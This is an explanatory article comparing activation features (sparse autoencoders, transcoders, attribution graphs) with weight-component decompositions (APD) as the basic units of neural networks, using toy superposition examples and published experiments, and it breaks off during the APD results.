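# Weight components versus activation features as the basic units of neural networks

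## How a neural network can be divided into parts

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Engineers design the training procedure, but training itself sets the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers with no labels to show what any of them is for. To explain a network, researchers first have to divide it into parts that they can study more or less separately, and they disagree about what those parts are. Most look for features, which are directions in the activations, the numbers that a network produces as it runs. A smaller group splits the weights into components and treats these as the network's mechanisms. Others think features and components belong to one description, or doubt that any single set of parts is the right one.

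If a network is divided into the wrong parts, even careful analysis of them will show little. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who studies neurons one by one in a network whose information does not correspond to individual neurons.

### Activations and weights

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers a layer produces are its activations, and they depend on the network's input. The weights, or parameters, are set during training and then stay the same for every input. In the simplest kind of layer, the weights form a matrix W, and multiplying the incoming list x by W makes each outgoing number a weighted sum of the incoming ones. The layer then adds a constant (the bias) to each sum and applies a nonlinearity. A common one is ReLU (rectified linear unit),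 which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a nonlinearity, a stack of these layers would be equivalent to a single layer. A neuron is one entry in a list of activations, usually one that passes through its own nonlinearity.

Activations and weights can both be described as points in a space. If a layer produces 1,000 numbers, its activation is a point in a 1,000-dimensional activation space, and each new input gives a new point. All the network's weights, written as one long list, form a single point in a much larger space, the parameter space, and this point stays fixed after training. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) describes activations as representing information, and weights as reading it, transforming it and writing the result into the next activations.

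Reading and writing have an exact meaning for rank-one matrices, the simplest kind. A rank-one matrix is the product uvᵀ of two vectors. Applied to an activation x, it gives u multiplied by the number v·x, which measures how far x points along v. The matrix therefore reads the direction v, writes the direction u, and ignores any part of x perpendicular to v. Every matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, almost always in more than one way. For example, the two-by-two identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, is the sum of a matrix that copies the horizontal part of a vector and one that copies the vertical part, but any other pair of perpendicular directions would work as well. Cao et al. point out that the weights alone do not show which split corresponds to anything the network does.

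Researchers test whether a part matters by ablating it, which means removing or shrinking it, and checking whether the output changes. They can set a neuron's activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. Using the average is less likely to push the network into a state it never reaches in ordinary use. To ablate a piece of a weight matrix, they multiply it by a number between 0 and 1. If the output stays the same, the network did not need that part on that input.

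### Why the ready-made parts fit badly

Modern language models are transformers, whose architecture already divides them into parts. Each layer contains an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention block has several heads that work in parallel to move information between positions in the text, and the MLP contains the neurons. The natural first idea is to explain the model one neuron, head or layer at a time.

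Some neurons respond to one recognisable property of the input, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated ones. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that neurons of the first kind seem to be rare in large language models. More recent evidence has weakened the case against neurons as basic units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, on choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. With the other neurons held at their average values, about 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly. Sparse autoencoders, the standard tool for finding features, needed about as many features. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look far worse partly because they used the output of the MLP, where the axes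 have no special status. Measuring at the neurons themselves, inside the MLP, reduced the number needed by a factor of about 100. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites similar evidence from a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. These results show that a task can depend on only a few neurons, but an explanation by neurons also requires each neuron to do only one task, which they don't establish.

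Attention heads have the same problem. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) discusses a head in a four-layer transformer that serves different functions in different contexts. Ablating such a head disrupts all of its functions at once, so the experiment shows that the head is important but not what it does. There is also evidence that one function can be spread across several heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) trained a replacement for attention made of simpler units and found that about 25% of them were spread across more than one head. That figure depends on how the paper defines a unit, and the paper notes that some well-known operations are mostly contained in a single head. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that layers are too coarse a unit, based on experiments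 that edit or intervene on one layer at a time.

The parts of any complete division add up to the same network, so accuracy alone cannot determine which units are basic. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) notes that a neuron-by-neuron description is perfectly accurate, but needlessly long and made of polysemantic parts. Basic units should also each do one job, and we should be able to leave out any unit whose job is not needed.

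Dividing a network into parts assumes that it has them. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) take for granted that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input, because otherwise nobody could separate it into functional units. They concede in a footnote that one must first accept, as a philosophical matter, that mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy models. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats the various approaches as descriptions at different scales, which could mean that there is no need to choose between them. That view works well for a neuron and a layer, but less well for features and weight components, which researchers propose for much the same role.

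### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, so a large layer could represent very many features if some overlap were tolerable. The overlap causes interference, in which one active feature looks like weak activation of several others. Interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs, because few are then active together.

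Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, and cites work in which such neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons for all its features. Superposition can be observed directly in small networks, and Elhage and colleagues built the standard example.

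Their toy network receives a list x of five numbers. Each is usually zero and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1, and each stands for one feature. A matrix W with two rows and five columns squeezes the list into a hidden activation of two numbers, h = Wx. The same matrix turned on its side, Wᵀ, expands h back to five numbers, and the network adds a bias and applies ReLU:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

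Training rewards the network for reproducing its input. If the inputs are always on, the network gives the two most important features a dimension each and drops the other three. When each input is off 80% of the time, it stores four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each input is off 90% of the time, it stores all five, and the columns of W form a pentagon.

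A column of W is the hidden activation when the corresponding input is 1 and all the others are 0. Suppose every column has length 1 and there is no bias. When only input 1 is on, each output before the ReLU is the cosine of the angle between column 1 and that output's own column. Output 1 is therefore 1. The outputs for the two neighbouring columns, 72° away, are cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and those for the two far columns, 144° away, are cos 144° ≈ −0.81. All four should be zero. ReLU corrects the two negative outputs by setting them to zero, but leaves the other two at 0.31.

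The bias counteracts those. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, calculated the pentagon's exact values when only one input is on at a time. The columns have length 1.170 and each bias is −0.282. Compared with columns of length 1, these columns multiply every product by 1.37, which compensates for what the bias subtracts from the correct output.

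| Input 1 on at full strength | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| WᵀWx | 1.37 | 0.42 | −1.11 | −1.11 | 0.42 |
| After adding the bias | 1.09 | 0.14 | −1.39 | −1.39 | 0.14 |
| After ReLU | 1.09 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |

For a full-strength input, the filter cuts the interference from 0.42 to 0.14. For any input below about 0.67, it removes the interference completely. An input of 0.5, for example, gives 0.40 at the right output and zero at the rest. But the filter also makes weak inputs come out too low, and those below about 0.21 come out as zero.

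The pentagon is a good arrangement only because the inputs are sparse, so features are rarely on together. When inputs 1 and 3 are both on at full strength, their columns add up to a vector that points exactly along column 2. The network then outputs 0.56 for feature 2, which is off, and zero for features 1 and 3, which are on.

### One network, two descriptions

The two hidden numbers are no help as units in this network. Rotate the whole pentagon by any angle and the output does not change, because WᵀW depends only on the lengths of the columns and the angles between them. No nonlinearity acts on the hidden layer to single out its axes. (Where something in the architecture does single them out, researchers speak of a privileged basis.)

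One way to describe the network properly is through its activations. The hidden activation is a sum of five fixed directions, each multiplied by the strength of its input:

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + x₄W₄ + x₅W₅

Here W₁ to W₅ are the columns of W. The parts are five feature directions in a two-dimensional space. Elhage and colleagues measure what fraction of a dimension is dedicated to each feature, which in this case is two fifths.

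The other way is to divide the weights. Braun et al. split W by column. For each feature c, they define a matrix Z⁽ᶜ⁾ that keeps column c of W, written W_c, and is zero elsewhere. This matrix equals W_c e_cᵀ, where e_c is the vector with a 1 in place c and zeros elsewhere, so it has rank one. It maps input c to the direction W_c. The five matrices add up to W exactly.

Braun and his co-authors propose these five matrices as the network's true mechanisms, and ablation shows why. When only input 1 is on, replacing W with Z⁽¹⁾ ablates the other four. The output stays the same for inputs below 0.67. At full strength, the only change is that the two stray values of 0.14 disappear, which makes the output slightly better than the original network's. Strictly, each mechanism should also include its own bias, but they keep the biases together as one part that is always active. Singular value decomposition,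 the textbook method for splitting a matrix into rank-one pieces, cannot produce these five matrices because it yields no more pieces than the rank of the matrix, and W has rank two.

The five feature directions overlap in activation space because they share only two dimensions, so the superposition is in the activations. Parameter space has ten dimensions for W alone, one for each weight, and the five component matrices are orthogonal there because each occupies its own column. The components and features match one to one, since the direction that component c writes is the direction of feature c. Anyone who has one list can work out the other, so in this network there is no point in arguing over which list contains the real parts. Methods that search the weights do recover these five components, with varying accuracy.

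Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, break the match by putting a two-by-two identity matrix between the squeezing step and the expanding step. The matrix returns its input unchanged, so the same five feature directions pass through it. But it has rank two, so it can be written as the sum of two rank-one pieces, and almost every input needs both. This layer therefore has five parts if we count features but two if we count weight components. Both counts are arithmetically correct, but that doesn't tell us which of them, if either, gives the parts of the network.

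## The view that features in activations are the basic units

On the feature view, the layer with the identity matrix has five parts, because five features pass through it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic hypothesise that features are the basic units of computation inside models, much as cells are the building blocks of living things. They warn against taking the comparison too literally, because cells are well defined and the researchers' notion of a feature is still fuzzy.

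The case for features starts from the fact that a neuron can detect a property in one step if an earlier layer represents it as a direction. The neuron's weights only need to match that direction. Elhage and colleagues point out that one step would not be enough if the property were stored nonlinearly. They expect networks to store information as directions because most of a network's computation is matrix multiplication. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words, gave early evidence of this. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as though one direction stood for gender.

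Some researchers work with features without claiming that networks consist of them. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) left open whether features are only a convenient description after the fact. But they found similar features in different models and took this as a sign that features exist beyond any one model.

### Three definitions of a feature

Researchers use the word "feature" for several things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and circuit nodes, and traces the confusion to a real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that the word can also mean either something inside the network, such as a direction, or a property of the input, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. The distinction matters when a direction responds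 to something other than the property it is labelled with.

For the property of the input, Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions:

- **Any function of the input.** This lets in too much. "Cat" and "car" seem to be features, while "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture of two, but all of them are functions of the input.
- **A property that people can interpret.** This leaves out anything a network has discovered and we have not. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, may rely on some chemical structure that nobody would recognise at first.
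- **A property to which a large enough network would reliably give its own neuron.** This allows for unfamiliar features and is meant to keep out mixtures. Elhage and colleagues wrote their paper with it in mind, but they call it slightly circular and advise against settling on a definition too early.

The third definition is also hard to apply because it refers to a hypothetical network. Even a very large network may keep many features in superposition, so the lack of a dedicated neuron in any one network is weak evidence that something is not a feature.

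A small example from Bricken and colleagues gives a further reason to doubt that neurons are the basic units. Suppose a network has a single on/off neuron and must predict which of four equally likely words comes next, and each word has its own feature indicating it. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the network predicts that word with certainty and otherwise gives the other three equal probability, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires for the first two features, the network always splits its probability equally between two words, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires for two features. Bricken and colleagues found such neurons even in networks they had trained to have no superposition. They gave up on building networks whose neurons each respond to one feature and decided to extract features from ordinary networks.

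Barez and colleagues give a more recent definition that doesn't rely on a hypothetical network. They define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on how the model expresses it. The structure need not be a direction. They review evidence that some representations are not linear, and conclude that treating features as directions is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law. Most tools for finding features still assume that features are directions.

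### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few entries of a large dictionary. Each entry is called a latent. Many researchers call the latents features, but they still need to find out whether each latent matches a feature of the network.

The SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x and computes how active each latent is. The decoder adds up the latents' directions in those proportions:

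f = ReLU(E(x − b) + e)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here E is the encoder matrix, b and e are biases, fᵢ is the activation of latent i, and dᵢ is its direction, a vector of length 1. The number of latents, m, is usually many times the number of dimensions of x. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the use of latents, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some SAEs use a top-k rule instead, which keeps the k most active latents for each input and sets the rest to zero.

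The sparsity term makes some directions better than others. In the pentagon network, a dictionary of two perpendicular axes and their opposites could rebuild every hidden activation perfectly, as could a dictionary of the five pentagon directions. But the sparsity penalties can differ. When only input 1 is on, at full strength, the hidden activation has length 1.17. The pentagon dictionary needs one latent, for a penalty of 1.17. If the axes lie at 45° to the activation, the other dictionary needs two latents of 0.83 each, for a penalty of 1.65. The pentagon directions have the lower penalty because they match the way the inputs vary. They still leave the ambiguity of superposition. When inputs 1 and 3 are both on, the code with the lowest penalty uses latent 2 alone, so the SAE makes the same mistake as the network.

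Bricken and colleagues chose SAEs, which have much the same architecture as an MLP layer, because they worried that more powerful algorithms for finding sparse codes might recover features that the network itself cannot access. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Training used only the activations, not their effects later in the network, so those effects could serve as a separate check on whether a latent deserves its label.

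### Transcoders and replacement models

An SAE describes the state of a network at one place. To explain a computation, researchers have to connect latents in one layer with latents in the next, and the MLP's nonlinearity gets in the way. A transcoder gets around this by predicting the MLP's output y from its input x:

f = ReLU(Ex + e)

ŷ = Df + b

It minimises ‖y − ŷ‖² plus a sparsity term. Each latent reads one direction and writes another, and its threshold is the only nonlinearity left.

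Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to the cross-layer transcoder. In a transformer, every attention block and MLP adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. A latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With x(ℓ) for the residual stream at layer ℓ and a(ℓ) for the latents that read it, the equations are

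a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ)x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ)a(1) + D(2→ℓ)a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ)a(ℓ)

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The loss is the sum of the squared errors over all layers plus a penalty of λ·tanh(c·‖dᵢ‖·aᵢ) for each latent, where ‖dᵢ‖ is the norm of the latent's full decoder vector and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, the total penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active latents rather than to their summed strengths.

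Swapping a model's MLPs for the transcoder gives a replacement model. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active on each token (a word or piece of a word). Its replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence. Anthropic's transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, had 30 million latents, with an average of 235 active on each token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model's transcoder.

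The replacement model disagrees with the original half the time, so it is a poor guide to any particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it for each prompt they study. They add back the difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs as error terms, and copy the original's attention patterns. The corrected version gives exactly the original's output by construction, so the agreement is not evidence that the latents are right.

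### From latents to an attribution graph

Lindsey and colleagues used these tools to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model outputs "Austin". It could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or through a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

They begin by running the prompt and recording which latents are active. For each pair of active latents, they then calculate how much the earlier one, s, contributes to the later one, t:

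contribution = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The weight of the connection from s to t sums every linear path from the directions that s writes to the direction that t reads. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the contributions to a latent, including those from the error terms and the words of the prompt, add up to its total input before the threshold. The latents and their contributions form the attribution graph, which can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. A pruning algorithm keeps the parts that most affect the answer. With the usual settings, it removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

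The researchers label the remaining latents by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand. In the Dallas graph, a "Dallas" group activates a "Texas" group, and a "capital" group activates a group that makes the model name a capital. Together, these groups promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut to the answer that skips the intermediate step, so both explanations are partly true.

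All of this describes the replacement model. To test it on Claude itself, Lindsey and colleagues changed the activations of the original model, pushing one group at a time to a negative multiple of its normal value. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but had little effect on the group for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened the group for naming a capital but left "Texas" almost unchanged. They also replaced the Texas latents with those for California from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered Sacramento.

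### How far the evidence goes

Results like this are the best argument for the feature view. The label "Texas" came from reading texts, and it correctly predicted the effect of replacing the latents in a model that people used. Such predictions are not always as accurate. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for a final digit of 6 in the sum 36 + 59, Claude answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same reasoning, suppressing the latents for 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. A successful intervention also doesn't prove that the latent is the only relevant unit. Barez and colleagues note that a direction that controls whether a model refuses requests may be only one of several structures that represent refusal.

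The methods have spread beyond Anthropic, which developed them. Its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released software for making attribution graphs of publicly available models. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other groups published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs. But Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes.

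Labels are less reliable than they first appear. Researchers usually choose a label by looking at texts that activate a latent, so they can miss texts that should have activated it but didn't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activated each latent. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 to at most a fifth. Human judges rated the new texts that failed to activate a latent as almost as close a match as real examples. These fractions are small, but the test had already excluded about four fifths of the latents sampled, mostly because they activated too rarely or did not respond to shortened examples. The average share of new texts that activated a latent also fell as dictionaries got larger.

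*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the latents accounting for most of the activation were harder to interpret than the rest, and more often near-duplicates of one another. An average that counts every latent equally therefore makes a dictionary look better than it is. The latents also change with dictionary size and random seed, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* concludes that they are underdetermined as mechanisms.

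### Tests against random baselines

If SAEs score well because they have found a network's features, an SAE that cannot learn features should score much worse. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

The first test used artificial activations with 100 dimensions, made from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of which were active at a time. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four kinds of SAE reproduced about 67% of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the directions (BatchTopK, for example, found 3). The fourth, which used a simple top-k rule, found 99.9%. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, the top-k SAE found 43% and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right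 directions.

Nobody knows the right directions for real models, so the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random versions. The first keeps the decoder's directions at their random starting values, and the second does the same with the encoder. The third, called "soft-frozen", lets each decoder direction move but keeps its cosine with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more. The scores below are for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Concept detection measures how accurately a single latent picks out a concept, such as the language of a text, and guessing would score 0.50. Fact editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact (for example, placing Paris in Japan) without altering others (that people in Paris speak French).

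| SAE | Variation reproduced | Concept detection | Fact editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version was also nearly as easy to label, with an interpretability score of 0.88 against 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing the usual tests does not prove that an SAE has found meaningful features.

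That conclusion is right about concept detection, where completely random directions score almost as well as learned ones. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. The other results are less damaging than the paper's summary suggests, because the summary compares the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each test, and no single baseline did about as well as the SAE on all of them. The soft-frozen version is also much less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting one, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a great deal about real features, and its good editing score may reflect that. But the score was still 0.68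 when the researchers raised the minimum cosine to the starting direction to 0.95, which allows a cosine of at most 0.31 with any perpendicular direction.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of SAEs. They did not test transcoders, so their experiment is not direct evidence about the Dallas graph.

### A different function from the network's own

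The main complaint against the Dallas graph is that its replacement model could reach the same outputs as the original in a different way. Even if the two matched perfectly on every text used in training, the replacement would be a different function made of different parts, and it might behave quite differently on unusual inputs. Researchers can measure the same problem by comparing transcoders with VPD, a method for decomposing the weights.

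Ameisen and colleagues themselves give an example using the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". A graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer contains a seven-step chain in which latents for Copenhagen activate more latents for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaces the chain with latents in the first layer that write to all the later ones. Replacing chains this way makes graphs easier to read, and it shortened the average path from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But the layer-by-layer graph also shows latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other across layers. If the original model works that way, the simpler graph hides part of the mechanism.

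Copying the attention patterns causes a similar gap. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces its answer "B" to a latent that marks the text after "(B)", but does not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The missing step is in the attention patterns, which the method does not explain.

Defenders of the method accept that the two models may use different mechanisms. They reduce the risk by training on varied text and by making the transcoder match the original model at every layer, not just at the output. They treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it on the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated latents in the original model, the effects on other latents had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graphs predicted (1 would be a perfect ordering). When they made the same changes in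 both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the differences grew over the following layers. Graphs are therefore more reliable for effects across a few layers than across many.

Some of the tests are also easier to pass than they look. The method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that certain effects on latents before that layer will agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's final output. By this measure, the switch from Austin to Sacramento is the strongest result in the Dallas case, because later parts of the original model must have responded to the California activations, although the result does not identify which weights produced that response.

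## The view that mechanisms in the weights are the basic units

Some researchers divide the weights themselves to find out which weights produce a response such as the switch from Austin to Sacramento. Braun, Bushnaq and Lee Sharkey developed this approach with colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and later moved to Goodfire, an interpretability company. Sharkey had done some of the early work on sparse autoencoders. He told Filan (2025) in *41*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that conceptual and practical problems with sparse autoencoders had led him to look for an alternative.

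### The case for parameter space

Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes a network's weights but not its architecture, so whatever the network learns must be in the weights. Braun and colleagues conclude that parameter space, which also contains the network as a whole, is the natural place to look for the parts of the learned algorithm. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, a 2025 podcast interview, Sharkey describes the weights, architecture and nonlinearities as the algorithm, with the activations "along for the ride".

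Activations can also contain distinctions that the network never uses. Sharkey gives the example of a network that recognises cats. A detailed search of its activations might turn up separate groups for cats in different positions. But if the rest of the network treats all cats alike, the network has only one cat variable. Sharkey concludes that researchers should find the computations first and use them to determine which variables count.

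Braun and colleagues look for mechanisms in the form of vectors in parameter space. Each should do part of what the network does, whereas the network's own vector does all of it and the zero vector does nothing. Because each vector has an entry for every weight, one mechanism can involve many neurons, several attention heads or more than one layer. It can also transform a plane of activations instead of a single direction. Suppose a network has one mechanism for the fact that the sky is blue. Its weights may belong to neurons in several layers, but Braun and colleagues contend that a single vector contains them all. Ablating that vector should change the output only when the network uses the fact.

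Working with the weights also avoids the gap between a model and its replacement. In their 2026 paper on language models, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this gap makes it hard to trace a transcoder's explanations back to particular weights, and so to plan an edit to those weights. Attention layers also consist of weight matrices, so the same method should apply to them without special adaptation, whereas the Dallas graph could not explain the attention patterns.

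The argument from training shows that the algorithm is somewhere in the weights, but not that its parts combine by simple addition. Braun and colleagues call this the assumption of parameter linearity. It held approximately in their toy networks, and it holds in theoretical constructions that pack many small circuits into one network. They leave open whether it holds for large trained models. Researchers also can't ignore the activations, because they have to run the network on inputs to find out which pieces it can do without.

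### Three requirements

Braun and colleagues choose among the possible splits with three requirements:

- Faithfulness: the components add up to the network's weights.
- Minimality: as few components as possible are enough to reproduce the network's output on any one input.
- Simplicity: each component uses as little computational machinery as possible. They measure this by its rank, added up over all the weight matrices it involves.

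Faithfulness is stricter than requiring the same outputs, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. Minimality favours specialised components. Without the simplicity condition, the undivided network would count as a perfect decomposition, because it adds up to itself and no input needs more than one component.

Components can still add up exactly to the original network's weights, with one component enough for any task, and reveal nothing about how that network works. For example, someone could train 99 unrelated networks, each good at one of the original network's tasks, and define a 100th component as the original weights minus the sum of the other 99. Braun and colleagues rule this out by counting components as inactive only if they can be ablated fully or partly, in any combination, without changing the output. In the example, ablating only some of the 99 would leave a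 jumble of unrelated weights. Bushnaq and colleagues later made this ablation condition a separate requirement, called mechanistic faithfulness.

### Counting bits

Minimality and simplicity both come from the minimum description length principle that the best description of some data is the shortest. Here the description has to state, for each input, which components affect the output and how strongly.

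Suppose there are C components, all of rank one, and recording the strength of one component's effect takes α bits. Recording all C strengths takes Cα bits. If only a few components matter, listing only those is shorter. Each one listed takes log₂C bits to identify and α bits for its strength. With 1,024 components, 8 bits per strength and 5 active components, the full record takes 8,192 bits and the short list takes 90.

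A component of higher rank still needs only one label, but it needs α bits for each rank. The description length for an input x is therefore

L(x) = log₂C × (number of active components) + α × (total rank of the active components)

The first term gives minimality and the second gives simplicity. Faithfulness does not follow from the formula, so Braun and colleagues add it separately.

The formula also determines when two rank-one pieces belong to one mechanism. Merging them saves a label, or log₂C bits, on inputs that need both. It wastes α bits on inputs that need only one, because the merged component includes a rank that the input does not use. With the numbers above, merging saves bits overall if inputs that need both pieces are more than 0.8 times as common as inputs that need exactly one. In the layer with the identity matrix, almost every input needs both rank-one pieces, so they merge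 into a single mechanism that copies its input.

But researchers choose how finely to divide the network by setting α. If α is zero, everything merges into one component, and as α grows without limit, every component ends up with rank one. Sharkey told Filan that he had not decided whether a trained network has a true decomposition or only a shortest and simplest explanation.

Filan asked why the method counts components per input instead of in total. If one input used components 1, 3 and 5 and another used 2, 4 and 6, the score would be as good as if both used the same three. The formula barely penalizes the extra components, because doubling the total number of components, C, adds only one bit for each active component. Sharkey replied that he wants inputs to share components and that training should push toward this. Faithfulness is a stronger reason to expect sharing. If components 1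 and 2 were copies of the same mechanism, their sum would contain it twice, while the network contains it once. A third component would have to cancel the extra copy, and ablating that component by itself would then change the output.

### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) turns these requirements into a training procedure. It starts from a chosen number of components, P₁ to P_C, each as large as the whole network and made up of random numbers. A training step has four parts:

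1. Run the original network on a batch of inputs.
2. Estimate how much each component matters to each output, using gradients.
3. Add up only the k components that matter most and run the network again with this sum as its weights.
4. Adjust the components to reduce three losses.

The gradient of an output measures how fast it changes as each weight changes. Multiplying the gradient by a component, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives an estimate of how much the output would change without that component. APD combines these estimates over all d outputs into one number, the attribution:

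A_c(x) = √( (1/d) Σₒ (∇fₒ(x) · P_c)² )

Here fₒ is output o of the original network and ∇ is its gradient with respect to the weights.

If the components already match the pentagon network's five column matrices and only input 1 is on, at full strength, the attribution is 1.25 for component 1, 0.19 each for components 2 and 5, and zero for components 3 and 4. The two small values come from interference that passes through the ReLU. If k is 1, the second run uses only component 1.

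In practice k is an average. Braun and colleagues select the largest attributions across the whole batch, so some inputs can use more components than others. The three losses are

L_faithfulness = Σ (θ − P₁ − P₂ − … − P_C)²

L_minimality(x) = D(original output, output using only the top k components)

L_simplicity(x) = Σ |λ|ᵖ

The first adds up the squared errors over all the network's weights, θ. In the second, D measures the difference between two outputs, such as the squared error. The name is slightly misleading, because k already fixes how many components are active, and the loss trains those components to be enough to reproduce the original output. Sometimes the researchers also train the second run to match some of the original's hidden activations, because the components could otherwise learn to produce the right output by a different computation.

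The third loss stands in for rank, which is the number of a matrix's singular values that are not zero. Gradient descent cannot reduce rank directly because rank changes only in whole steps. Each singular value λ measures how strongly a matrix acts along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The loss adds up |λ|ᵖ over all the matrices in the active components, with p no greater than 1. Mathematicians call the corresponding measure of a matrix its Schatten norm. This penalty favours low rank. With p = 0.9, it is 1 for a matrix whose only nonzero singular value is 1, and 1.46 for a matrix of the same overall size with two equal singular values of 0.71.

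Training minimises a weighted sum of the three:

L = L_faithfulness + β L_minimality + α L_simplicity

### Results in superposition

Braun and colleagues tested APD on the pentagon network and on a larger one that compresses 40 inputs into 10 hidden dimensions. They matched each column of W with the component whose corresponding column pointed in the most similar direction, then compared the two columns' directions and lengths.

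| Network | Average cosine | Average length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 hidden dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 40 inputs, 10 hidden dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 |

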